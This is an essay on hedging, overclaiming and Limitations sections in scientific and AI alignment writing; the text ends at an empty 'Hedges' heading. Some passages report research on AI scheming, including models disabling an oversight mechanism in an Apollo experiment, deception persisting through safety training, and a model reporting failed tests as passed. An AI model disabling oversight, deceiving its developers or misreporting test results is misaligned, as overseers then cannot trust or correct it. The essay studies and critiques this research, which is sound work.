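To measure uncertainty in thousands of papers, researchers often count hedges, because a computer can do it easily. Pei and Jurgens (2021) tested how well this works in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*. Trained annotators read descriptions of scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts, and rated how certain each one sounded on a six-point scale. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

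Findings with more hedges did sound less certain, but the correlation was a moderate 0.55, so the number of hedges accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ratings. One of the paper's examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship," expresses strong doubt about the cause but contains no hedge from the standard lists, so a count would miss it.

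The 0.55 comes from a sample that Pei and Jurgens had partly balanced, choosing the first 1,000 findings so that half had no hedge, 35% had one and the rest had more. They also trained a simple model to predict the ratings from how often each hedge word appeared. Its predictions had a correlation of −0.02 with the real ratings, which is no better than guessing. A language model that read the whole sentence reached 0.63. It's odd that the hedge words did so badly here when a plain count had done moderately well. This may be partly because the simple model had to learn a separate weight for every hedge word, and many of those words are rare.

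It also matters what the authors are unsure about. Pei and Jurgens distinguished six things:

- **Number:** a specific quantity, as in "approximately 250 individuals".
- **Extent:** how large a share or a change is.
- **Probability:** whether something happens or is linked to something else.
- **Condition:** what the finding depends on.
- **Framing:** how the authors present it, as in "we suspect" or "we conclude".
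- **Suggestion:** what people should do about it.

Findings sounded much less certain when they expressed uncertainty about a probability or a suggestion, but uncertainty about a number or an extent had little effect. For example, "the model deceived users in approximately 15% of runs" and "the model possibly deceived users" each contain one hedge, but only the second leaves open whether the model deceived anyone.

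### Whether scientists hedge less than they used to

James and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that hedges and similar markers of uncertainty have become less common in academic writing. "More confident, less formal" (Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) covers psychology writing from 1970 to 2016. Yao and colleagues (2023) tracked hedging in science articles over 25 years.

Papers can hedge less without overclaiming more. Authors might have better evidence than they used to, give a confidence interval where an older paper would have said "appears", or leave out hedges that were only polite. A count of hedges can't distinguish these changes from an increase in overclaiming. But if authors once followed Myers's rule and have since stopped, readers can no longer assume that an unhedged claim is old and settled.

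The evidence is mixed for the common assumption that journalists remove scientists' hedges. A small study from the 1980s found that popular accounts did this. Choi and colleagues labelled sentences about genetically modified crops by hand and found uncertainty in 28% of 78 newspaper sentences and 20% of 75 sentences from scientific abstracts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pei and Jurgens later used their language model to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with news reports of the same findings, and the news reports expressed less certainty. The last two comparisons did not include forum posts, but both are reasons to doubt that formal writing is always more cautious.

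### RIGOURATE

Hedge counts measure how confident an author sounds. Finding overclaiming also requires looking at the evidence, which James and colleagues designed RIGOURATE to do. They collected papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, along with the reviews. They kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, which left 659 from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS.

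Eight language models then picked out 10,641 sentences from the abstracts and introductions that stated the authors' main claims, and voted on which passages, tables and figures in the rest of the paper supported each one. The researchers checked samples by hand and judged the models right in over 98% of cases for the claims and over 91% for the evidence. Each model also scored how far a claim's wording went beyond its evidence, from 0 for well stated to 1 for clearly overstated. The models scored each claim once using the paper alone and again with each of the paper's reviews.

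Seeing a review raised 51% of the scores and lowered 33%, but the average change was only 0.028. Low scores mostly rose and high ones mostly fell. James and colleagues take this as evidence that the reviews calibrated the models. Regression to the mean could equally explain it, because when scores are noisy, an extreme score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the model reads in between. The eight models also agreed with one another more closely after reading the reviews, which is better evidence that the reviews helped.

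To see whether people would agree with the models, James and colleagues asked two evaluators with PhD-level training to rate 30 of the claims on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between the human and machine ratings was 0.62, which is respectable for such a subjective judgment but is not the percentage of ratings that matched. Two people rating 30 claims also provide little evidence that the scores on more than 10,000 can be trusted.

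Finally, they trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.65 with the panel's average score and differed from it by about 0.15 on average. Since it learned from the panel, it would also have learned any mistakes that the eight models share.

### What RIGOURATE found about causes

In their introduction, James and colleagues say a case study shows that overstatement "often stems from missing substantive detail and surface-level phrasing". The case study concerns a single paper, which one of them had co-written, about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training. They rewrote a claim from it by hand in stronger and weaker forms and left the evidence unchanged. When they called the movement "one of several dynamics", the claim scored 0.1. When they called it "consistent" and wrote that it "clarifies" neglected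 regions, the claim scored 0.6, and when they wrote "we formally prove", it scored 0.85.

This test is good evidence that the tool responds to wording. But the researchers created the overstatements, so the test can't show what leads other authors to overstate, let alone what "often" does. The claim about causes is therefore an overclaim by RIGOURATE's own standard, and it appears in the introduction, a section the tool would check. The highest-scoring version is also false rather than merely exaggerated, because it includes the words "we formally prove" and the paper contained no formal proof.

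In an appendix, James and colleagues applied Pei and Jurgens's categories to their whole set of claims. Higher-scoring claims expressed more certainty about probability ("will", "guaranteed"), extent ("fully", "completely") and number, while words such as "show" and "demonstrate" were slightly less common in them. An editor looking for overclaims might therefore do better to question "fully" than "show". However, some of this pattern comes from the scoring method, because the scoring models were instructed to look for exaggerated wording.

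The tool has other limits. James and colleagues kept only papers on which reviewers agreed, which may have excluded many of the disputed claims that a reader would most want to check. The tool also compares claims only with the evidence inside the paper, so it wouldn't catch an author who, like Ruth, left out unfavourable tests. James and colleagues warn that a high score is a reason for a person to look more closely, not grounds for rejecting a paper. They didn't design the tool for forum posts.

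### Chimpanzees and scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment researchers overclaim in papers too. It examines research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, and compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

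A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Many people took this as a new phrase, though she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The researchers who lived with these animals wrote down the most impressive feats and rarely asked how often such feats would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange.

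Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and words that attribute a mind to the system without good reason. They quote the abstract of a 2024 Apollo Research paper, which states that five language models "can recognize scheming as a viable strategy and readily engage in such behaviours". In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers gave models a goal and told them that "nothing else matters". The models then came across information suggesting that their developers wanted something else. They had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism, and sometimes did.

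It is easy to confuse a model's capability to scheme with a propensity to scheme, meaning a tendency to do so without being pushed. The experiment is decent evidence of the capability. "Readily engage" suggests a propensity, but a model that has just read "nothing else matters" has been pushed fairly hard. The researchers could have written, "When we told models to pursue a goal at all costs and let them disable oversight, they sometimes did." That is still alarming, and a policymaker who read it would know what happened.

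The Apollo researchers also wrote that the transcripts generally make it "very clear that models understand that they are scheming". They based this on the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and researchers disagree about how faithfully such text reflects what a model is computing. Following Turner's advice to substitute a duller phrase, they could have written "The models wrote about deceiving their developers and then did it", which keeps the observation and leaves out the claim about understanding.

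The comparison with apes gives researchers a list of mistakes to check for, but the failure of one research programme is hardly evidence that another will fail, and Summerfield and colleagues note that AI systems did master language. They say that the methods used up to mid-2025 can't support strong claims "either way", and that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

### "Almost certainly" and "could not"

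A claim can also grow stronger from one part of a document to another. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about whether its models could cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safety case's abstract uses the words "almost certainly incapable", while the figure that sets out the argument uses "could not".

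If "almost certainly" means 97%, the figure leaves out a 3% chance of severe harm. A reasonable defence is that a diagram of an argument states the conclusion and leaves the confidence to the text. Gwern similarly writes unhedged sentences under a confidence label. But people copy figures into slides without the abstract. Hedges in prose get lost too. Chen and colleagues cite a 2001 study which found that scientists often leave them out when they paraphrase one another's claims.

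### One argument as a post and as a paper

In August 2022, Richard Ngo posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the EA Forum. He wanted to explain to machine learning researchers why training a very capable AI might give it goals its developers don't want. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann then turned the post into a paper, which they released as a preprint (2022), kept revising, and published at ICLR (2024). The table compares the post with the revised preprint.

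| Subject | Forum post | Revised paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion | Without action, AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | AGIs "could learn to" pursue goals that conflict with human interests | Softened |
| Deception | Once AIs can reason about their training, "they'll learn to deceptively pursue misaligned goals" | They "could learn to act deceptively" | Softened |
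| Danger to humanity | "Very plausible" that AGIs could threaten human survival | "We speculate" that they could pose a significant threat | Softened |
| AI systems of the time | Most probably follow rules of thumb and don't pursue goals | "We need not take a firm stance" | Withdrawn |
| Honesty | AIs "will learn to value obedience and honesty less over time" | "With luck", they will also learn goals that prevent serious misbehaviour, though loopholes may defeat this | Replaced by a doubtful hope |
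| When AGI may surpass people | "Within the coming decades" | "In coming years or decades" | Sharpened |

The authors also dropped the structure of Ngo's post, which forecast three phases. In the first, AIs learn a mixture of good and bad goals. In the second, they understand their own training and learn to deceive people. In the third, they seek power and become too capable for people to supervise. The paper instead describes three properties that an AGI could have. These cover much the same dangers, but the paper does not predict that they will arrive in that order. Its introduction also omits the post's argument that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' while neural networks regularly grow by that much.

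Several claims gained evidence. The paper supports the idea that an AI can competently pursue the wrong goal by describing an experiment in which an agent had to collect keys to open boxes. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went on collecting far more than it could use. Ngo and colleagues ran their own tests for the claim that AIs will come to know facts about their own situation. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about itself, and it could always tell whether a news article was too recent to have been in its training data.

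The new evidence mostly supports the argument's premises, and gives much less support to its conclusion. A model that can date a news article has one of the skills it would need to behave well in training and badly afterwards, but that doesn't show that it would behave this way. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive, so the study shows that deception can persist but leaves open whether it would arise by itself. Ngo and colleagues do mention this, and also admit that their news test covered only one kind of change in a model's input.

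Ngo was candid in the post, where he called his claims "strong claims, which it's reasonable to be uncertain about" and said near the end that he expected few readers to agree with all of them. The paper instead has a short cautionary section, "A Note on Pre-Formal Conjectures", about things that nobody has yet clearly observed or formalised. It works much like an epistemic-status tag, but comes after the introduction. The conference abstract is closer to a real tag, since it describes the work as a "position paper" about "hypothetical AGI systems". It also omits the preprint abstract's warning that misaligned AGIs might "irreversibly undermine human control over the world".

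The comparison can't show whether peer review made Ngo more careful, because he had also gained two co-authors, a different audience and more than a year of new research, and he may have changed his mind.

He probably hadn't changed it as much as the new abstract implies. Later, the preprint says that AGIs trained with human feedback "will likely learn to plan towards misaligned internally-represented goals", which is about as strong as anything in the post. RIGOURATE looks for abstracts that claim more than the body of the paper supports, but this abstract claims less than the body does. "Will likely" implies a credence above 50%, whereas the abstract's "could" is compatible with 5%, so someone who read only the abstract might easily greatly underestimate how worried the authors were.

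## Limitations sections and what they disclose

A Limitations section collects a study's main weaknesses in one place, usually at the end, rather than hedging sentence by sentence. Few scientists used to write one. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama et al., 2025) cites a 2007 finding by Ioannidis that only 17% of articles in leading journals mentioned limitations, and only 1% did so in the abstract. Large AI conferences now make authors address limitations, and some require a separate section.

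### How conferences enforce disclosure

*Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced that authors would have to complete a checklist at the end of each NeurIPS submission, including the question "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" They could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and answering "no" was not grounds for rejection. By 2024, authors also had to justify each answer, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024). The first question that year was about overclaiming, specifically whether the claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope".

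Authors have an obvious reason to say as little as possible about limitations. NeurIPS (2022) acknowledged their fear that reviewers might use "complete honesty about limitations" as grounds for rejection, but said it could be worse if reviewers found a weakness the authors hadn't mentioned. It also promised to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations.

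That promise is hard to keep. Suppose an author admits that the main experiment used only one model, and a reviewer recommends rejection because one model can't support the paper's claim. The reviewer has properly penalised the weakness rather than the honesty, but the same paper might have been accepted if the author hadn't disclosed the limitation.

There seems to be no direct test of whether reviewers keep the promise. The closest evidence is about disclosing AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers papers that were identical except for a statement about the use of AI in the research, and the reviewers gave lower scores to the papers that disclosed it. The paper points out that if every paper disclosed AI use and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. This is a good argument for making authors disclose limitations too, because an author who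 volunteers them competes against authors who don't. But it works only if reviewers penalise everyone about equally, and the AI reviewers lowered some papers' scores more than others'.

Two leading conferences on language processing went further than NeurIPS. EMNLP (2022) required a section titled "Limitations" after the conclusion and before the references. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and the organisers said they would automatically reject any paper without one. ACL adopted the same rule in *Main Conference* (2022), its call for papers for the 2023 meeting. In *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies*, Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023) told reviewers not to punish authors for complying, because a community that rewards only the positive side of research encourages hype, which damages the whole field's credibility.

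ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for these conferences, has required a Limitations section since December 2023. Authors may not use it to introduce new results. Reviewers get a list of faults to report, which includes a missing Limitations section.

### What 16,067 sections contain

*What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,067 Limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. One language model split each section into short statements, and a second labelled every statement by type, such as a limit on the study's scope or a plan for future work. The second model could also suggest new types, which the researchers accepted, merged or rejected. To test the labelling, the researchers labelled sections from 150 papers by hand. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.644 among the human labellers and 0.647 with the model included,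 so the model disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with one another.

The mandates clearly made Limitations sections more common. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the mandates, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. Conferences didn't always carry out the threat of automatic rejection, since 30 of the 1,376 papers accepted at EMNLP 2022 had no Limitations section. Across all the conferences with a mandate, 95 accepted papers lacked one. Fifty of these discussed limitations elsewhere, and the researchers found no discussion of limitations in the other 45.

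A limitations section can also fail to disclose any limitations. In 2025 alone, Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 sections in which the model had labelled no statement as a limitation. When they read these, they found authors proposing to extend the work beyond A and B without saying that they had tested only A and B, though a careful reader could infer it.

Since the mandates, the median section has been about 140 words long, roughly the length of an abstract. The average number of different limitations rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, which the researchers attribute to authors covering more kinds of limitation in the same space. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the model labelled the 2020–2022 sections using a list of 18 limitation types and the later ones using a longer list.

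Mentions of limited scope changed the most, rising from about 30% of sections in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Among these, limits related to model size grew fastest, such as warnings that a result might not hold for larger models. Mentions of problems with the method became less common after 2021, and mentions of scope overtook them at almost exactly the time of the first mandate.

Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against concluding that the mandate made authors swap serious admissions for safe ones, because researchers were also rapidly adopting large language models, which gave them new limits on scope to report. The early sample is also small and self-selected. Judging by the paper's counts, fewer than 300 of the 16,067 sections date from before the mandates, and apparently only 19 come from ACL 2020. Researchers wrote those early sections voluntarily, perhaps because they had an unusual problem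 with their method to explain. Once everyone had to write a section, they would naturally most often say that they hadn't tested everything, since that is true of every study.

### What authors put next to a limitation

Thaeprasit and colleagues also examined what came immediately before and after each limitation. They compared the actual order of statements in each section with 2,000 random shuffles.

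| Type of statement | Position | Observed share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future work | Just after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Justification | Just after a limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Attempt to fix the problem | Just after a limitation | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results | Just before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |

These are shares of the neighbouring statements that weren't themselves limitations, so the first row doesn't mean that authors follow 40% of their limitations with future work.

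The researchers call a plan or an excuse that accompanies an admitted limitation a "soft landing", because it may make the limitation seem less serious. They call strong results stated before the admission a "preemptive buffer". This second pattern was most noticeable when authors admitted that their method performed badly. Strong results made up 23.3% of the statements preceding those admissions.

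The differences are real but modest, and the researchers say they can't confirm that authors intended them. If authors tend to open the section with what they achieved and close it with what they will do next, strong results will come before limitations and future work will come after them more often than in a random shuffle, even if nobody is trying to soften anything. Justifications also aren't always excuses. Readers can learn from "We tested one model because the others don't allow access to their internal states" that the gap will be hard for anyone to fill.

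### Whether a required section becomes routine

Al Azher and colleagues argue in *BAGELS* that authors who have to list limitations sometimes choose generic or irrelevant ones, or hedge so much that readers learn little from the section. ACL Rolling Review says a common fault in answering its checklist is to say "yes" to every question, even those that don't apply to the paper. Software may not solve this problem. Goldberg and colleagues built an AI assistant to compare authors' checklist answers with their papers, and found that an author could get higher scores by having an AI rewrite the justifications, even when the rewrite included fabrications.

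The figures in *What Limits Us?* give the critics some support. An average section has 176 words and three kinds of limitation, which leaves fewer than 60 words for each, and some of those words go to future work and justifications. The paper also reports that about 97% of the pairings between a research area and a type of limitation didn't differ significantly from the average for the field. It calls this homogeneity, which may be too strong. Many limitations are rare and the test was strict, so it could easily have missed real differences between areas.

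The best defence of the mandate is that even a routine admission can give readers something to check. "We tested only models with up to eight billion parameters" is an easy admission to make, and hundreds of papers could include it. But someone who wants to apply the result to a far larger model then knows that nobody has tested it there, and a critic knows which experiment to run. This matters in alignment, where many worries concern systems more capable than any that researchers can test.

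The defence works only for statements that name a specific limitation. "Our findings may not generalise" would be true of almost any paper and doesn't tell a reader what to check. The ACL organisers tried to prevent this by writing that merely mentioning that results are for English only "probably does not reflect what we expect". They preferred authors to say that a method works mostly for languages with limited morphology, like English. A reader can then predict that the method will struggle with Finnish, which has many more word endings, and may do better with Mandarin, which has very few.

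### The probability that is missing

Authors seldom state in a Limitations section how likely their main claim is to be wrong, and ACL Rolling Review doesn't ask them to. It asks them to discuss strong assumptions, what would happen if those failed, and the scope of their claims. In their own Limitations section, Thaeprasit and colleagues name three weaknesses but give no probability that any of them affects a main finding. They relied on what authors chose to report, their correlations don't establish causes, and they gave the model each section without the rest of the paper.

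Suppose a paper lists three independent weaknesses, any of which could overturn its main result. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the figure is about 27%. The authors may have a fair idea of which estimate is closer, but they would write the same list in both cases.

A limit on scope is different, because it doesn't necessarily make the main claim less likely. For example, the researchers whose model reported failed tests as passed didn't test any other models. That doesn't weaken a claim about their model alone, but it leaves a claim about language models in general mostly without evidence. If their abstract makes the general claim, admitting the limit at the end of the paper doesn't fix the abstract, so NeurIPS is right to ask about claims and limitations separately.

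### Thorstad's case for outside reviewers

No one requires forum authors to disclose their work's limitations. David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the nontrivial probability gambit, thinks effective altruists rely far too much on writing that hasn't been peer reviewed. He doesn't discuss Limitations sections, but his argument explains why a forum post can easily go without one. Before publication, a journal sends a manuscript to at least two specialists, who can criticise it anonymously, and the editor can refuse to publish until the author responds. Forum readers comment after publication, may know little about the subject, often have to deal with the author afterwards and can't require changes. Thorstad adds that even when Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews, it told authors who the reviewers were, and he had never heard of it scrapping a report because of a negative review.

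Thorstad argues for peer review by citing studies of grants and economics journals, which found that work reviewers rated highly later attracted more citations. This is evidence that reviewers can recognise work their colleagues will use, but it doesn't show that peer review makes authors more candid.

Comparing the limitations that authors state with those that reviewers find is a better test. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, used a language model to extract limitations from 2,700 NeurIPS papers and their reviews. It found six or seven in the average paper and another ten to twelve in the reviews. The model counted any criticism by any reviewer, and some of those criticisms were probably mistaken or about things like missing comparisons, so the difference doesn't show that authors hid most of their problems. But reviewers evidently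 add a lot to what authors disclose. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so readers can check them for limitations that a paper leaves out.

The strongest reply in defense of forum comments is that they do the same job in public, with no limit on the number of reviewers. A commenter got lc to withdraw a criticism of *AGI Ruin*, and titotal's critique led the AI Futures Project to correct its model. Anyone can read those exchanges, whereas a journal's readers usually see only the version that satisfied the referees. Formal review is also less dependable than Thorstad's description might suggest. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions to NeurIPS in 2021, and one rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Reviewers are also in short supply. ACL Rolling Review (2026), which received about 17,000 submissions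 in May 2026, describes a "reviewing crisis" and has begun to cap the number it reviews.

This reply is good for famous posts but much weaker for the rest, because a conference assigns reviewers even to papers that nobody is excited about, while a forum post gets only the critics it attracts. The EA Forum copy of Thorstad's essay, for example, got no comments. Randomness in which good papers get accepted also matters less here than whether reviewers catch bad ones, and Rogers and colleagues say that a NeurIPS experiment showed reviewers to be fairly reliable at catching bad papers. Even when a commenter finds a serious flaw, the author can leave the post unchanged, and people who read only the post won't learn of the flaw.

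AI reviewers might ease the shortage, but they may be worst at what matters most here, which is finding limitations the author didn't state. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) compared human and AI-written reviews of 500 papers with the limitations stated in those papers, and found that the AI reviews matched them much more closely. An author who listed only minor weaknesses could therefore steer an AI reviewer towards them. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may be more independent.

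### A "Limitations" field for forum posts

A contributor to the EA Forum proposed that posts there include limitations sections, as academic papers do, but without peer review. The contributor had sampled twenty posts with many votes and guessed that about 30% of such posts had significant problems in their reasoning, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. If that means six of the twenty, sampling error alone would produce an interval about that wide, without counting any mistakes in judging the posts. The contributor suggested, among other remedies, adding two fields to the form for writing posts, one for epistemic status and one for limitations, and expected authors to need two minutes for the first and thirty for the second.

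One commenter objected that the forum needed to make posting easier, and that features of this kind could drive away talented newcomers. The proposer, who had already advised anyone nervous about posting to ignore the suggestions, answered that the software could relax the requirements for new users. The proposer also pointed out that authors could add these notes without waiting for the developers. At ACL and EMNLP, fewer than one paper in ten had a Limitations section when it was optional, which suggests that few authors would add the notes voluntarily.

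Some forum authors disclose the limitations of their posts even though no editor can require it. For example, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote a sceptical post about AI risk and listed its weaknesses in the post itself.

The proposal for new fields had both an epistemic-status tag and a list of limitations. In the tag, the author warned that the post was mostly subjective, apart from one small sample and one source of hard data. In the list at the end, the author repeated much of this and also admitted not knowing whether the new features would be worth the time they took. That admission is more damaging because it applies directly to the main recommendation, and readers couldn't have inferred it from the tag.

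### Tags and limitations sections compared

| | Epistemic-status tag | Limitations section |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Usually above the first sentence | Usually after the conclusion |
| Obligation | None | Compulsory at ACL and EMNLP; NeurIPS requires an answer about limitations but not a separate section |
| Specificity | Often one level of confidence for the whole post, though authors can write anything | Usually several named weaknesses, but seldom how much each one matters |
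| Who enforces it | Nobody, though commenters may complain | Organisers and reviewers |

The difference in position is partly due to how much control authors have over layout. Forum authors can put a doubt wherever it will be most useful, including in the first line, while conference authors have to put theirs after the conclusion, when they have already stated the main claim in the title, abstract and introduction. Conference authors are still allowed to repeat the most serious limitation in the abstract.

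Enforcement is also weaker than the last row might suggest, because checking that a section exists is much easier than checking that it is complete. An organiser can find a missing heading with a simple search, but to discover that a section omits the worst problem, a reviewer has to find that problem independently.

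## What readers take from tags, numbers, hedges and caveats

Even a complete list of limitations is useful only if it affects what readers believe. The main experiments on how readers respond to stated uncertainty used climate reports, unemployment figures, cancer trials and news stories. None of the experiments described below tested epistemic-status tags, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment writing.

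### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed list of probability words, much as Gwern's website does, but it also defines each word with a numerical range. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words as the panel intends.

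The 223 participants came from the University of Illinois community, and 60% were students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated what probability the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest they might have meant. Some people saw only the sentences. Others could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. The rest saw a numerical range next to the probability word in every sentence.

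| Word | Official meaning | Median reading without a number in the sentence | Median reading with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader thought "unlikely" and "very unlikely" both meant a one in three chance. Awkward sentences may have contributed. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent, and anyone who lost track of the double negative would have answered near the wrong end of the scale. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

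The medians also don't show how much readers disagreed. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Two people can therefore read the same sentence, infer probabilities more than 20 percentage points apart, and both believe they have understood the author. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication". The readers' age, sex and opinions about climate change didn't consistently explain their answers.

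The table of definitions helped only a little. Readers who could consult it gave ranges that fell entirely within the official ones 14% of the time, compared with 6% for readers who couldn't. (These figures exclude one phrase that wasn't in the official guidelines.) This weakens the case for quanticle's proposal of a closed list of epistemic statuses. Even if LessWrong had adopted one and defined every word on a help page, most readers might have kept using their own definitions.

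Putting the numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Some of the remaining misses were probably small, since the median answer for "very likely" was 90%, right on the boundary.

Readers also noticed how precise the numbers were. When the researchers replaced the official range for "very likely" with one only five points wide, the readers' own ranges shrank from 23 points to 11. That is useful if the author has grounds for the precision, but otherwise, as with Robins's 17.42%, readers will believe in precision that doesn't exist.

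One American campus is a narrow sample, but a much larger study had similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers to the sentences brought interpretations closer to the official meanings and made them more alike across languages.

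This pull towards 50% can make disagreements look smaller. Suppose one author calls a catastrophe "very likely", meaning over 90%, and another calls it "very unlikely", meaning under 10%. Their estimates are more than 80 percentage points apart. A reader who interpreted both phrases at the medians in the table would take them to mean 86% and 33%, a gap of only 53 points, and would think both authors more moderate than they are.

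An organisation could instead change its definitions to match how people already use the words. Budescu describes an attempt in which researchers based new boundaries on Americans' answers and applied them to answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones, so most still didn't fit. The increase came from changing the definitions and not from better understanding, since the readers' answers were the same.

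Official bodies don't agree on what the words mean either. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that research unanimously criticises using probability words alone. A list of numerical meanings alongside the text should help, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often ignore such guidelines. Budescu says most people prefer words because they feel natural, and avoid exact numbers because these can suggest a precision that the author doesn't have. Yudkowsky and others made the same complaint about bare probabilities.

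Giving a probability as a number also doesn't clarify a vaguely described event. In the Illinois experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, so vagueness may not be the cause. Still, Budescu and colleagues sensibly advise authors to define the event first, because otherwise readers may disagree about what the probability refers to. The same advice applies to anyone publishing a P(doom).

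### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some authors leave out their doubts because they fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in Britain with four online experiments and one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. A control group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third group saw the estimate and read that there was some uncertainty around it and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

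On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 in the control group, 4.3 among people who saw the range and 3.5 among those who read the sentence. Trust in the report's writers was about 4.6 with or without the range, and 4.2 with the sentence.

In the four online experiments combined, stating the uncertainty in a sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and showing it as a range lowered trust by 0.15. If we picked one person at random from the control group and one who had read the sentence, the person from the control group would trust the number more about 65% of the time. If the second person had seen the range instead, this would happen about 54% of the time. The sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly lowered it.

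The range showed readers that the unemployment figure was probably within 5% of the truth, while the sentence left them to guess how wrong it could be. That gave them good reason to trust the estimate less, so the result doesn't simply show that people trust numbers and distrust words. An epistemic-status tag with only the word "uncertain" has the same fault as the sentence. "About 60%, and I'd be surprised if more evidence took me below 40% or above 75%" is closer to the range.

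A light hedge may have no effect on readers. In one experiment, readers thought a figure described as "estimated" was no more uncertain than the figure alone. In another, some people saw a range four times as wide as others did, or read "a lot higher or lower" instead of "slightly higher or lower", but this made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers lacked the context to know whether a range was wide. If alignment readers respond in the same way, they may notice that a post's tag expresses doubt without taking in how much.

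In an experiment on the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the headline figure seem slightly more uncertain but didn't significantly affect trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. They found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but, again, didn't affect trust in its source.

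The topic also mattered less than one might expect. In an experiment about migration, people who opposed immigration trusted the official figures less than others did, but both groups responded the same way when told about uncertainty. This is mildly encouraging for writing about AI risk, where many readers have already taken a side.

All these figures described the past or present, and statisticians had calculated the ranges from data. Nobody can calculate a range for P(doom) that way, and readers may be less forgiving about forecasts. Maximising trust is also the wrong goal. If an author's 25% is mostly a gut feeling, readers ought to trust it less than an unemployment figure, and a format that made them trust both equally would mislead them. Candour didn't increase trust in these experiments either, so an honest author can conclude at most that giving a numerical range reduces trust very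 little.

### Hedges

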